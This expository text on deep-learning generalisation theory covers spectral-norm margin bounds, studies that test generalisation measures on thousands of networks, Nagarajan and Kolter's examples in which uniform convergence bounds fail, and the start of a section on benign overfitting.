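D = [ Σ (‖W_k − Z_k‖₂,₁ / ‖W_k‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2), summed over the layers k.

The 2,1 norm adds up the distances that each unit's incoming weights have moved, across all units in the layer. The number of weights appears in the bound only inside a logarithm.

The proof depends on how precisely the weights must be known to determine the scores to within about γ. Replacing each weight matrix with the nearest one on a finite list causes a small error in that layer's output, and each later layer can multiply the error by up to its spectral norm. When the product of the norms is large, the lists have to be very fine and therefore very long. The logarithm of the number of networks that can be built from these lists takes the place of ln|F| in the classical bound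 for finite classes. The result is still a uniform convergence bound over a class of networks defined by their norms.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar formula by adding random noise to the weights. With h units per layer, their version has

D = L·√h · √( Σ ‖W_k − Z_k‖_F² / ‖W_k‖² ).

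The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Their theorem uses the distance of the weights from zero, while the formula here uses the distance from their values at the start of training, as later comparisons did.

They first prove a limit on how much the scores can change when every layer changes a little. This limit is proportional to the norm of the input, the product of the layers' spectral norms, and the sum of the layers' relative changes. They then choose noise small enough to leave the margins mostly intact, and the guarantee worsens as this noise gets smaller relative to the weights. Both groups agree that the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, in its final form, is never worse than the other bound, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

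Earlier bounds multiplied the Frobenius norms of the layers. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, whose weights are random with variance 1/1,024, has a Frobenius norm of about 32 but a spectral norm of only about 2. Over five such layers, the Frobenius norms multiply to about 34 million and the spectral norms to about 32, so the 2017 bounds were a large improvement.

### A five-layer example

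Suppose a network has five layers of width 1,024 and is trained on n = 50,000 images, each a vector with Euclidean norm at most B = 10. Nearly all training examples have a margin of at least γ = 10, so B/γ is 1. Suppose also that training has moved each layer's weights by a Frobenius distance of twice the layer's spectral norm.

In the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, D is then 5 · 32 · √20, or about 716. Dividing by √n, about 224, gives 3.2. If every spectral norm is 1, the second term equals 3.2, which already makes the bound vacuous. The term rises to 102 if every norm is 2 (a product of 32) and to about 780 if every norm is 3 (a product of 243).

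In Bartlett and colleagues' bound, D depends on how the movement is spread within each layer. If only one unit per layer moves, D is about 22, and the second term is 0.1 when the spectral norms are 1, and 3.2 when they are 2. If all units move equally far, D is 716 again.

For comparison, Neyshabur and colleagues use a bound based on the VC dimension, which is of order Lh/√n, or about 23 here. The norm-based bound is therefore tighter than the VC bound if the spectral norms are 1, but can be looser if they are 2. Even a layer of random weights can have a spectral norm of 2.

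The noise in the proof is also tiny. With spectral norms of 2, the formula of Neyshabur and colleagues sets its standard deviation to about 0.000003, some ten thousand times smaller than a typical weight in the random layer above. It is this small because the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every layer stretches the input as much as it can and the noise changes the output as much as possible. PAC-Bayes bounds that give useful numbers instead measure how much noise a particular network tolerates.

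A better proof alone could not remove the product of spectral norms, because Bartlett and colleagues showed that the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r is at least proportional to r. A bound without the product has to use some further property of trained networks. They suggest replacing the worst-case stretching with an average over real data, but leave open whether this would work.

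### Telling real labels from random ones

The bound varies with the labels. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with real labels and once with random ones, using plain SGD without regularisation. The product of the spectral norms was larger for random labels, and it rose with the generalisation gap during training. The Euclidean norm of the weights did not track the gap this way. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

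The raw margins of the two networks looked similar. When Bartlett and colleagues divided each margin by the complexity term in their bound, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. By the same measure, MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10, and MNIST with random labels was slightly harder than CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that it has little effect on test error.

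The measure is less convincing on CIFAR-100, which sorts similar photographs into 100 classes and came out about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues call this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. But real labels can be learned at least in part, so a good measure should presumably show them as easier than random ones.

These results answer the objection that a bound must have the same value for real and random labels, but they only compare the sizes of the margins. In the example above, the bound could be 100 for real labels and 1,000 for random ones, and it would allow any test error in both cases. Bartlett and colleagues also note that nobody had shown that SGD finds networks with large normalised margins, which a full explanation would have to show.

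### What happens with more data

If the norms stayed fixed as the training set size n grew, the bounds would fall like 1/√n and eventually become useful. In the five-layer example, reducing the bound from 102 to below 0.9 would take almost 13,000 times as many images. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the norms do stay fixed.

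The networks had five layers of width 1,024 and were trained on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using SGD with a batch size of 1 and a step size of 0.1. Training stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With γ = 10, the first term of the bound is then at most 0.01, so the bound's value depends almost entirely on the second term.

Test error fell like n^(−0.43). The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Both 2017 bounds therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68, despite the √n in the denominator. At these rates, with 16 times as much data, the error falls to about 0.30 of its value while the bounds rise about 6.6-fold. Since √n grows 4-fold, the factors that depend on the weights must grow about 26-fold.

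Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the measurement in other settings. The table converts their exponents into the effect of 16 times more data.

| Setting | Test error multiplied by | Bounds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, width 1,024, batch size 1 | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| The same, with γ set to the median margin | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| Width 128, batch size 1 | not given | 13.5 |
| Width 2,000, batch size 1 | not given | 8.9 |
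| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Batch size 32 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Setting γ to the median margin counts half the training examples as errors, so the bound on the error rate is at least 50% before the second term is added. This choice slows the growth of the second term but doesn't stop it.

With batches of 32, the bounds do fall with more data, but too slowly. So norm-based bounds don't always grow with the training set. They do so mainly with very small batches, and less in shallow networks. But small batches don't harm generalisation. With 16,384 training examples, Nagarajan and Kolter found slightly lower test error for smaller batches, while the bounds were about two orders of magnitude higher.

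Part of the growth in the norms seems to come from noise in SGD. Two runs on the same examples in a different order ended with weights further apart when the training set was larger. When two runs used different training sets but the same starting weights, every network on the straight line between the two solutions had the same test error as the solutions. SGD apparently moves the weights a long way in directions that hardly affect predictions on new images, and the norms include all of this movement.

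Another cause could be the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, which keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. The norms might then depend heavily on when training stops. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained with the squared error, which doesn't have this problem, and the distance from the start still grew like n^0.35 and the product of spectral norms like n^0.3.

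They also considered whether margins explained the bounds' failure. A network could have a simple boundary between classes and still produce unusually high scores at the training examples. Its margins would then be much larger on training data than on test data, and a bound derived from margins would have to cover that difference even though the test error was low. On MNIST, however, the difference between the average training and test margins fell like n^(−0.33) and was well below 10 for large n. An accurate bound on this difference would therefore have improved with more data, but the existing bounds did not.

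Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, published a smaller version of the experiment as runnable code. The task is to separate points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.2, using training sets of 256 to 16,384 points. Three bounds, including a newer one for two-layer networks, grow with the training set size n here too. The accompanying post extends the concern to all existing bounds for deep networks. This is too strong, because Arora and colleagues' bound for very wide networks falls with n when the labels follow a suitable smooth rule.

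### Five requirements for an explanation

Nagarajan and Kolter list what a bound should do if it is to explain why deep networks generalise:

- It should be small, ideally below 1.
- It should vary with width and depth as the test error does. Wider networks often generalise better, so it should not grow with width.
- It should apply to the network that SGD produces, without later modification or added regularisation.
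- It should rise when a larger share of the training labels is random.
- It should fall as the training set grows, at the same rate as the test error.

They added the last requirement and knew of no bound that met all five. The two spectral bounds apply to the original network and respond to random labels, but they are far too large, grow exponentially with depth when the norms exceed 1, and can increase with n. The bound based on counting weights, Lh/√n, correctly falls as n grows but does not depend on the labels. Bounds with useful values applied to compressed or noisy versions of the network.

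Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that the problem is uniform convergence itself. Others asked whether a bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and tried three choices for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, step size, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser), which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They trained each network to the same low training loss, because otherwise the loss would have predicted much of the generalisation gap, and discarded the networks that did not reach it, which were fewer than 5%.

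Jiang and colleagues then used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether networks with a higher value of a measure also had a larger generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it gets every pair wrong, and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. A measure can score well for the wrong reason. One that depended only on a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore computed a second score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth measure scores 0.11 on this.

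| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap with noise of 2 points added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

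The spectral bound's score of −0.537 means it ordered about 77% of pairs the wrong way round. Its worst result was for depth, at −0.908, because deeper networks had smaller gaps but larger products of norms. Dropout caused a similar problem, since more of it usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. Measuring the weights from zero instead of from their starting values improved the spectral score, but it stayed negative.

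The path norm did better. It is the sum, over every route through the network from an input to an output, of the squared product of the weights along that route. The best measure, which ordered about 74% of pairs correctly, was a form of sharpness. It is based on the change to the weights that most increases the training error, with the change to each weight scaled to that weight's size.

Networks that took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a score of −0.264. This seems to conflict with the idea that faster training leads to better generalisation, although the stability theorem of Hardt and colleagues does not compare networks with different settings.

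The experiment does not contradict the earlier evidence from AlexNet, because Bartlett and colleagues changed the labels and kept the training procedure the same, while Jiang and colleagues kept the labels and changed the training procedure. The spectral measure can reflect the greater difficulty of random labels and still fail to predict which of two ordinary networks will generalise better. Jiang and colleagues consider random labels an artificial test for this reason. Their own networks were all fairly small image classifiers.

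### When averages hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging a measure by its average performance. They argued that a measure meant to express a theory of generalisation should not fail badly in any situation the theory covers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN, and compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect, such as a depth of two or three. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds and ignored differences in the generalisation gap that were too small to distinguish from chance.

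Across 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of configurations for which it predicted the wrong direction every time. This is a severe standard, since one bad case is enough to fail, so the results for separate settings are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but some based on Frobenius norms increased with the size of the set, mostly in small, shallow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found similar increases in larger networks. Norm-based measures did best at predicting the effect of the step size. Nearly all measures failed to predict the effect of depth. The effect of width was hard to judge because it barely changed the generalisation gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained after the check for chance differences.

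The two studies are not directly comparable, because most networks in the earlier one used dropout and none in the later one did, and because Jiang and colleagues did not filter out chance differences. But in both studies, the path norm and some flatness measures did fairly well on average, and the spectral measures did poorly.

A linear example from Dziugaite and colleagues helps explain how a correct bound can rank networks wrongly. A support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If the classes are far apart, a short vector is enough, and the test error has a provable bound that depends on the vector's length. But the predictions depend only on the vector's direction. The length reflects how well the data separate, so it is informative about test error only if the training procedure doesn't change it for some other reason.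 In deep networks, dropout, small batches and extra layers all seem to change the length for other reasons.

### Norm measures since 2020

Later tests have made the path norm look less reliable too. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on n examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, with n between 100 and 50,000. With SGD and momentum at a step size of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as n grew. With Adam at the same step size, it was near 0.1 and showed no steady trend. With Adam at a step size of 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as n grew. The test error hardly differed between the three settings.

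The same change to Adam's step size also reversed the path norm's response to random labels. As Zhang and Louis randomised more of the labels, the norm rose at one setting and fell at the other. So even the response to random labels, the main success of the 2017 bounds, can depend on a training setting that has little effect on accuracy.

A PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which had very different test errors. A measure based on the functions that random weights produce ordered the three datasets correctly. But it doesn't account for the optimiser, so it can't explain how training choices affect generalisation.

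Leroux and colleagues survey trajectory bounds, several of which depend on the geometry of the path that the weights take, such as the total length of the shortest tree connecting the points along it. Such lengths also depend on the scale of the weights, unless one measures distance by the change in the losses.

Zhang and Louis prove that this scale can be misleading. In networks whose output does not change when the weights are scaled up, they match a run with fixed step size and weight decay to one with an exponentially growing step size and varying weight decay. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second, and any measure that depends on their size, can become orders of magnitude larger.

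## Nagarajan and Kolter's argument against uniform convergence, 2019

In many of Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements, norm-based bounds grew with the size of the training set, but the choice of norms could have been the cause. Some other property of trained networks might define a class of functions small enough for uniform convergence to give a useful bound, and testing properties one at a time could never rule this out. In the second half of their NeurIPS 2019 paper, Nagarajan and Kolter therefore presented classification problems in which training produces an accurate classifier, yet no uniform convergence bound that limits the gap between training and test error in both directions can be much below 1.

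### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

Removing functions from a class can only lower a uniform convergence bound, and norm-based bounds exclude those with large norms. Nagarajan and Kolter take this idea to its limit by keeping only the functions that the algorithm returns on data from the given distribution.

To define this class, fix everything random in training that doesn't depend on the data, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Each training set S then leads to exactly one function, h_S. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ may ignore some unlucky training sets, as long as their total probability is at most δ. Let G be the collection of training sets that remain, and let H be the functions learned from the sets in G. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest number B for which some choice of G gives

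|test error of h − error of h on S| ≤ B, for every h in H and every S in G.

The function h and the dataset S vary separately, so the inequality has to hold both when h was trained on S and when h was trained on a completely different set in G.

No valid two-sided uniform convergence bound for this algorithm and distribution can be smaller than B. Removing one more function from H would exclude a function that the algorithm returns on one of the remaining training sets. The Locus Lab post gives the extreme example of a class containing a single function, where the bound is tiny but doesn't apply to the function that training returns on another training set. Choosing the best G also requires complete knowledge of the distribution, which nobody has for photographs, so B is tighter than any uniform convergence bound a theorist could compute in practice. If B is close to 1, then two-sided bounds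 based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or any weight norm are at least as large.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

The main example is a linear classifier, because a failure of uniform convergence is more surprising in a simple model. Each input has a signal part s and a noise part z. The signal is s = 2yu, where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise z has D Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 32/D, all independent of the label.

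The classifier computes the score w_s·s + w_z·z and predicts its sign. All weights start at zero, and training takes a single gradient step of size 1 that raises the score of the correct label on every training example. Each example adds its label times its input to the weights. The signal parts are identical after this multiplication, so they add up to

w_s = 2n·u, while w_z = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₙzₙ.

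For n = 100 and D = 100,000, the table gives the score multiplied by the true label, so a positive number means a correct answer.

| Input | From the signal | From its own noise | From other examples' noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 0, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | 0, give or take 1 | about −28 |

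The signal always contributes 2nu·2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4. A new example's noise is independent of w_z, and their dot product has mean 0 and standard deviation 32·√(n/D), or about 1. The classifier is wrong only if this product falls below −4, which happens for about one new example in 25,000.

w_z already contains a copy of each training example's noise. The product of that noise with itself is its squared length, about 32, which raises the total to 36. If we keep the signal and the label but change the sign of every noise coordinate, the 32 becomes −32 and the total drops to −28. Random variation of about 1 is too small to offset this, so the classifier is practically certain to get all 100 reversed examples wrong.

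In each input, the noise is about 28 times longer than the signal. The classifier still works on new data because all 100 examples push the signal weights in the same direction, whereas the noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Chatterjee proposed the same mechanism for real networks, with shared directions growing fastest. But the noise remains in the weights, where the noise part, w_z, has length 57 and the signal part, w_s, has length 20.

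### Why the reversed dataset cannot be set aside

S′ denotes the training set S with all its noise reversed. The classifier h_S has a test error near 0 and an error of 1 on S′, so B must be close to 1 if S′ belongs to G. It seems easy to avoid this conclusion by excluding S′ from G, because S′ is a single, very unusual dataset and the guarantee doesn't have to cover every dataset.

S′ is unusual only in relation to S. Gaussian noise is as likely to be z as −z, so S′ has the same distribution as S. S is also the reversed version of S′, so every dataset is bad for some classifier. Excluding all the bad datasets would therefore leave none, and keeping only one from each pair would exclude half of the total probability, far more than δ.

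Uniform convergence requires us to choose a single set of datasets, G, for all the classifiers together. If we could choose G separately for each classifier, we could leave out its bad dataset, since any single dataset has probability zero.

The proof makes this precise by drawing S at random and adding up the chances of four obstacles:

- S is not in G. The probability is at most δ, by the definition of G.
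- S′ is not in G. The probability is again at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The test error of h_S is above ε. The probability is at most δ if D is large enough.
- h_S gets at least one example in S′ right. The probability is at most 2δ/3.

Together these come to at most 11δ/3, which is less than 1 when δ is at most 1/4. So whatever G we choose, some training set S avoids all four obstacles. At δ = 0.05, at least 81% of training sets do. For any such S, the function h_S is in H and the dataset S′ is in G, and therefore

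B ≥ |test error of h_S − error of h_S on S′| ≥ 1 − ε.

### What Theorem 3.1 states

Theorem 3.1 of Nagarajan and Kolter puts the two halves together. For any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4, suppose D is at least a constant times the larger of n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε). Then the generalisation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and yet

B ≥ 1 − ε.

The constants in the proof are conservative. At n = 100 and δ = 1/4, the proof requires D to be at least about 900,000, although the direct calculation above works at D = 100,000.

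Surprisingly, B is large here even though every function in H can have a test error below ε. The class no longer contains the functions with very high test error that usually make such bounds loose. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the bound remains nearly vacuous even if one fixes the signal weights at their learned values and restricts the noise weights to any set of probability 1 − δ.

A standard norm bound for linear classifiers fails, as expected. It limits the gap to twice the length of the weight vector times the length of an input, divided by the margin times √n. With the numbers above, this is 2·60·5.7/(36·10), or about 1.9. The length of the weight vector is 6√n, so n cancels and a larger training set doesn't lower the bound. The labels contain no errors, so the norm can't be growing because of fitting wrong labels.

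Many bounds for networks use a stricter loss than the error rate. This loss is 1 for a mistake, falls steadily as the margin of a correct answer grows from 0 to γ, and is 0 for larger margins. The theorem covers this loss for γ up to 1. For larger γ, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the training loss plus B is at least 1/2 with probability greater than δ. A bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ therefore can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

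Setting the noise weights to zero after training would give a different classifier, with very few weights, a low test error and a good bound. The theorem rules out any uniform convergence bound that would extend this guarantee to the original classifier.

The example depends on n in an artificial way. The length of u is 1/√n, so the two classes move closer together as the training set grows, and the task is different for each n. If we instead hold u at length 0.1, its value for n = 100, the signal's contribution grows with n and reaches 32 at n = 800. Beyond that point the classifier also gets the reversed examples right, and the argument no longer applies. With the paper's scaling and a fixed D of 100,000, test error rises with more data, from 0.004% at n = 100 to about 11% at n = 1,000. Nagarajan and Kolter call this rise a minor artefact. They argue that if the classifier also had to estimate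 the signal's direction from examples, the error from that estimate would shrink with n and dominate the total, provided D is large enough.

### The same failure in other models

The Locus Lab post restates the argument as a general lemma. Suppose an algorithm has zero training error and test error at most ε on nearly every training set S. Suppose also that for nearly every S we can construct a second dataset S′ that h_S misclassifies completely, and that S′, considered on its own, has the same distribution as S. Then B is at least about 1 − ε. The lemma does not require a linear classifier or separate noise coordinates.

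The paper's simplest example is a made-up learner. The inputs are Gaussian, and a fixed rule labels them. The learner returns this rule, except that it gives the wrong answer at the exact negative of each training input. Its test error is zero because a finite set of points has probability zero. But the negated training inputs form a dataset with the right distribution, and the learner is wrong on all of them, so B is exactly 1. The argument needs only a region of mistakes that new examples almost never fall in and that moves with the training set. One could see this as a defect of uniform convergence, or as a sign that a two-sided bound is stronger than anyone needs.

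A third model is an infinitely wide network with exponential units and fixed random weights in its hidden layer. Each input has D signal coordinates with total length √D/2 and D noise coordinates with total length of about √D. Here too one can calculate the result of training exactly. Learning an example x with label y adds

y·exp(‖(x + v)/2‖²)

to the score of any input v. For a new input, this is about exp(0.75D) for each training example of the same class and exp(0.5D) for each one of the other class, so the network answers correctly once D is large enough. Now take a training example, keep its noise, and reverse its signal and its label. The original example contributes exp(D) to the score of this altered copy, which outweighs everything the other examples add, and the network gives the copy the original label. That label is now wrong.

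In the linear model, D has to be larger than n. In the exponential model, D only has to grow like ln n, so the failure doesn't depend on having more noise coordinates than examples.

### Two concentric spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter designed these examples to be exactly solvable. They also wanted to see the effect in a ReLU network trained in the ordinary way with SGD, on data without useless coordinates. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained the network to tell which sphere a point came from.

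The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units and about 100 million weights. Nagarajan and Kolter trained it with batches of 64 and a step size of 0.1 until 99% of the training points had a margin of at least 10. The number of training points, n, ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000, and test error fell roughly as 1/√n over this range.

Nagarajan and Kolter built S′ by moving every point in the training set S straight onto the other sphere and switching its label to match. Points spread evenly over one sphere stay evenly spread after the move, so S′ has the same distribution as S. The trained network misclassified all of S′, even when it contained more than 60,000 points, although nothing in the training procedure was designed to cause this.

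Plots of the boundary between the classes show how this happens. Around a training point on the inner sphere, the region that the network assigns to the inner class bulges out past the outer sphere. Around a training point on the outer sphere, the boundary dips inside the inner sphere. Near two random test points, the boundary is irregular but mostly runs between the spheres. A moved point is only 0.1 away from the training point it came from, while two independent points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. New points therefore rarely fall into these bulges and dips, but the points of S′ always do.

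The Locus Lab post repeats the experiment on a smaller scale, with 500 dimensions, 10,000 hidden units and radii of 1 and 1.2. For training sets of 1,024 to 8,192 points, the error on S′ was at or very near 1.

The lemma is proved, but its main condition was checked here by experiment, and the result depends on the settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and S′ perfectly, so the lower bound on B no longer holds. According to the Locus Lab post, the effect may also disappear if training stops early or if the training set is large enough for a given network. Moving the spheres closer together, widening the network or training for longer can then bring it back.

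Nagarajan and Kolter don't think this makes the example a special case. B depends on full knowledge of the distribution, while the bounds that people compute for real networks assume very little, perhaps only a limit on the length of the inputs. When the spheres are far apart, the boundary may still have small bulges that stop short of the other sphere. We could imagine two closer spheres that fit inside the bulges, and a bound that also had to hold for them would be vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter call this argument "(very) informal" and offer no experiment to support it. It is plausible, but it concerns the bounds now in use, whereas the theorem was meant to cover the best possible bound.

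### The conjecture about deep networks

From these cases, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD on large networks generally finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a small one. The large-scale shape determines nearly all predictions on new data. The small-scale complications are around the training examples, in regions that new data rarely reach, so they have little effect on test error. A two-sided bound still has to account for them.

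Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate this with very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of the weights. The learned weights of such a network might split into a part that captures the real pattern and a part that gradient descent has picked up from accidental features of the training set, like w_s and w_z in the linear example. Uniform convergence might give a good bound for the first part alone, and one could then try to prove separately that the second part rarely changes a prediction. Useful bounds already exist for networks that have been compressed or perturbed with random noise, and Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that these changes may work by suppressing the accidental part.

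None of their experiments tests the conjecture on photographs, and it is hard to see how the lemma could be applied to them. The lemma requires a way to transform a training set into another with exactly the same distribution that the network misclassifies. Gaussian noise and spheres have symmetries that make this possible. For photographs, the obvious transformation is mirroring, but a good classifier also labels a mirrored dog correctly. The evidence from handwritten digits is indirect. The norm bounds there are far too large and grow with n in several settings, as one would expect if the conjecture were true, but weak bounds could have other causes.

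One such cause is unusually high scores at the training points, though the experiments on digits had largely ruled this out. The linear classifier does have these high scores, with 36 on training examples and 4 on new ones. But the theorem doesn't rely on them, because it also holds for the plain error rate, which ignores the size of the score.

### Bounds that differ by function, and PAC-Bayes bounds

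The argument also applies to bounds based on weight norms, even though these give each trained network its own number, while B is a single number for the whole class. The best possible bound for a particular function h_S is the largest difference between its test error and its error on any dataset in G. At δ = 0.05, at least 81% of training sets have their reversed version in G too, and for each of these the bound for h_S is at least 1 − ε. So the bound is nearly vacuous for most of the functions that training returns.

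A PAC-Bayes bound looks more likely to escape, because it normally limits only how far test error exceeds training error. It concerns a randomised classifier, which draws its weights from a distribution Q. If a is this classifier's error on the dataset and b its test error, the bound comes from a limit on

a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This expression is zero when a = b and grows as they differ in either direction, so the result comes from a two-sided bound, although people state it in one direction. For a = 1 and b = 0.01, as might happen on a reversed dataset, the expression is 4.6. The limit on it is small only if Q is close, relative to n, to a distribution fixed in advance.

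To obtain a bound for an ordinary network, theorists centre Q on the trained weights and then account for the randomness. Some choose random changes small enough to leave most margins intact, as Neyshabur and colleagues did in 2017. For the linear example, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that such a bound is at least 1 − 3.5ε. Others add a term for how much the random changes alter the error, and the lower limit for these bounds is only about 0.22 when ε is small. Nagarajan and Kolter describe both results as nearly vacuous, but for two equally common classes a bound of 0.22 would be better than guessing. Their theorem doesn't rule out a bound that low, though it doesn't show that one can be achieved. They suspect, but don't prove, that no other way of removing the randomness gives a truly one-sided bound.

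The class could also depend on the training set, so that each S has its own collection of functions. If that collection contained only h_S, the bad dataset would not loosen the bound. According to the Locus Lab post, stability bounds do this, and the negative result does not apply to them. Existing data-dependent bounds mostly use larger collections, such as all networks whose outputs change slowly around the training points. According to the post, there is no reason to expect such a condition to exclude the harmful functions. This is an argument about likelihood, not a theorem.

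### How far the result reaches

The theorem depends on the bound being two-sided. In every example, the large difference comes from a function whose test error is low but whose error on some dataset is high, which is the harmless direction. A bound that only limited how far test error exceeds training error would not have to cover this case. According to the Locus Lab post, one-sided bounds "do work in our examples", but all existing tools are two-sided because two-sided bounds are much easier to prove.

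Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, ruled out one-sided bounds as well, under the additional assumption that the class is useful for at least two distributions with opposite signals. They justify this assumption on the grounds that whoever designs a bound doesn't know the true signal beforehand. The linear example shows why the assumption is enough. If we reverse the signal in every example of the training set S, keep the noise and the labels, and train on the result, we get a good classifier for the opposite distribution, so the class must contain it. On the original S, this classifier scores −4 + 32 = 28 and makes no mistakes. On new examples from the original distribution, it scores about −4 and is nearly always wrong. This time the test error exceeds the training error by nearly 1, so the one-sided bound has to be close to 1.

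Their theorem concerns classifiers whose margin is nearly the largest possible for weights of a given length. In the linear case, it applies when n is below the squared ratio of noise length to signal length, which is again 800 for the numbers above. Glasgow and colleagues also prove that these classifiers predict well in the same regime, so low test error can be proved there by other means. They have a similar result for a two-layer network on a task that no linear classifier can solve, but it requires units that compute max(t, 0) raised to a power between 1 and 2. For ordinary ReLU units, the power is 1 and the range in which networks generalise but uniform convergence fails shrinks to nothing, so they don't expect the effect there.

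Nagarajan and Kolter state another limit of their argument, which is that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. But weight decay would probably not help in their linear example. To give every training example a score of 1, weights on the signal coordinates alone need a length of 5, while weights on the noise coordinates need only about 1.8. A penalty on length therefore favours memorising the noise. Glasgow and colleagues make this point for their own version of the task and attribute it to a lack of data. Neither paper shows what regularisation would change for large networks on real images.

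Nagarajan and Kolter consider one algorithm on one distribution at a time, so their argument also doesn't affect the classical link between uniform convergence and learning under every distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorems cover a linear classifier and an infinitely wide network with unusual units. For an ordinary ReLU network, their evidence is an experiment with two spheres that have to be close together, and for deep networks on real data they offer a conjecture. The paper therefore doesn't prove that every uniform convergence bound for deep learning is vacuous, though people sometimes summarise it that way. Even the Locus Lab post comes close to this, with its claim that any such bound fails to explain generalisation in networks trained by SGD. Arora and colleagues' bound for very wide networks also uses uniform convergence, and it can give useful numbers.

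The title of Nagarajan and Kolter's paper claims only that uniform convergence "may be unable" to explain generalisation. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, limits the claim to "some example overparameterized settings". *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that Nagarajan and Kolter "argued" that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning, and "argued" is the right verb for a claim about deep networks in general.

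## Models in which fitting noise does little harm, 2018 to 2026

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier predicted well even though its weights retained noise from the training inputs, but all its training labels were correct. Other theorists looked for models that fit wrong labels exactly and still come close to the best possible test error, a phenomenon they call benign overfitting. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes this as noise that a model stores but does not express. Someone could reconstruct every training label from such a model, including the wrong ones, yet the wrong labels hardly affect its predictions on new inputs.

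A weighted average of the training labels can fit noise with little harm. If each training example's weight grows without limit as a new input approaches it, the average fits every training label exactly. A wrong label then causes only a narrow spike in the predictions, because farther away the labels of neighbouring examples outweigh it. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov proved that such averages can learn at the best possible rate, as Bartlett, Long and colleagues recount in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). Networks don't average labels in this way, so much of the theory concerns linear models with more parameters than training examples.

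### The smallest weights that fit the data

A linear model predicts w·x. If it has more weights than examples, many different weight vectors usually fit the same labels exactly, and Zhang and colleagues asked in 2016 which of them SGD finds. Starting from zero, SGD can only reach combinations of the training inputs. If it reaches zero training error, it finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, because any other exact fit adds a vector at right angles to every training input, which increases the norm. Gradient descent in Arora and colleagues' very wide networks is similarly restricted to combinations of the gradients of the outputs.

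If a single example has input (1, 2) and label 5, the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit it. Starting from zero, SGD can only move the weights along the direction (1, 2), so it finds the second solution, whose squared length is 5, compared with 25 for the first.

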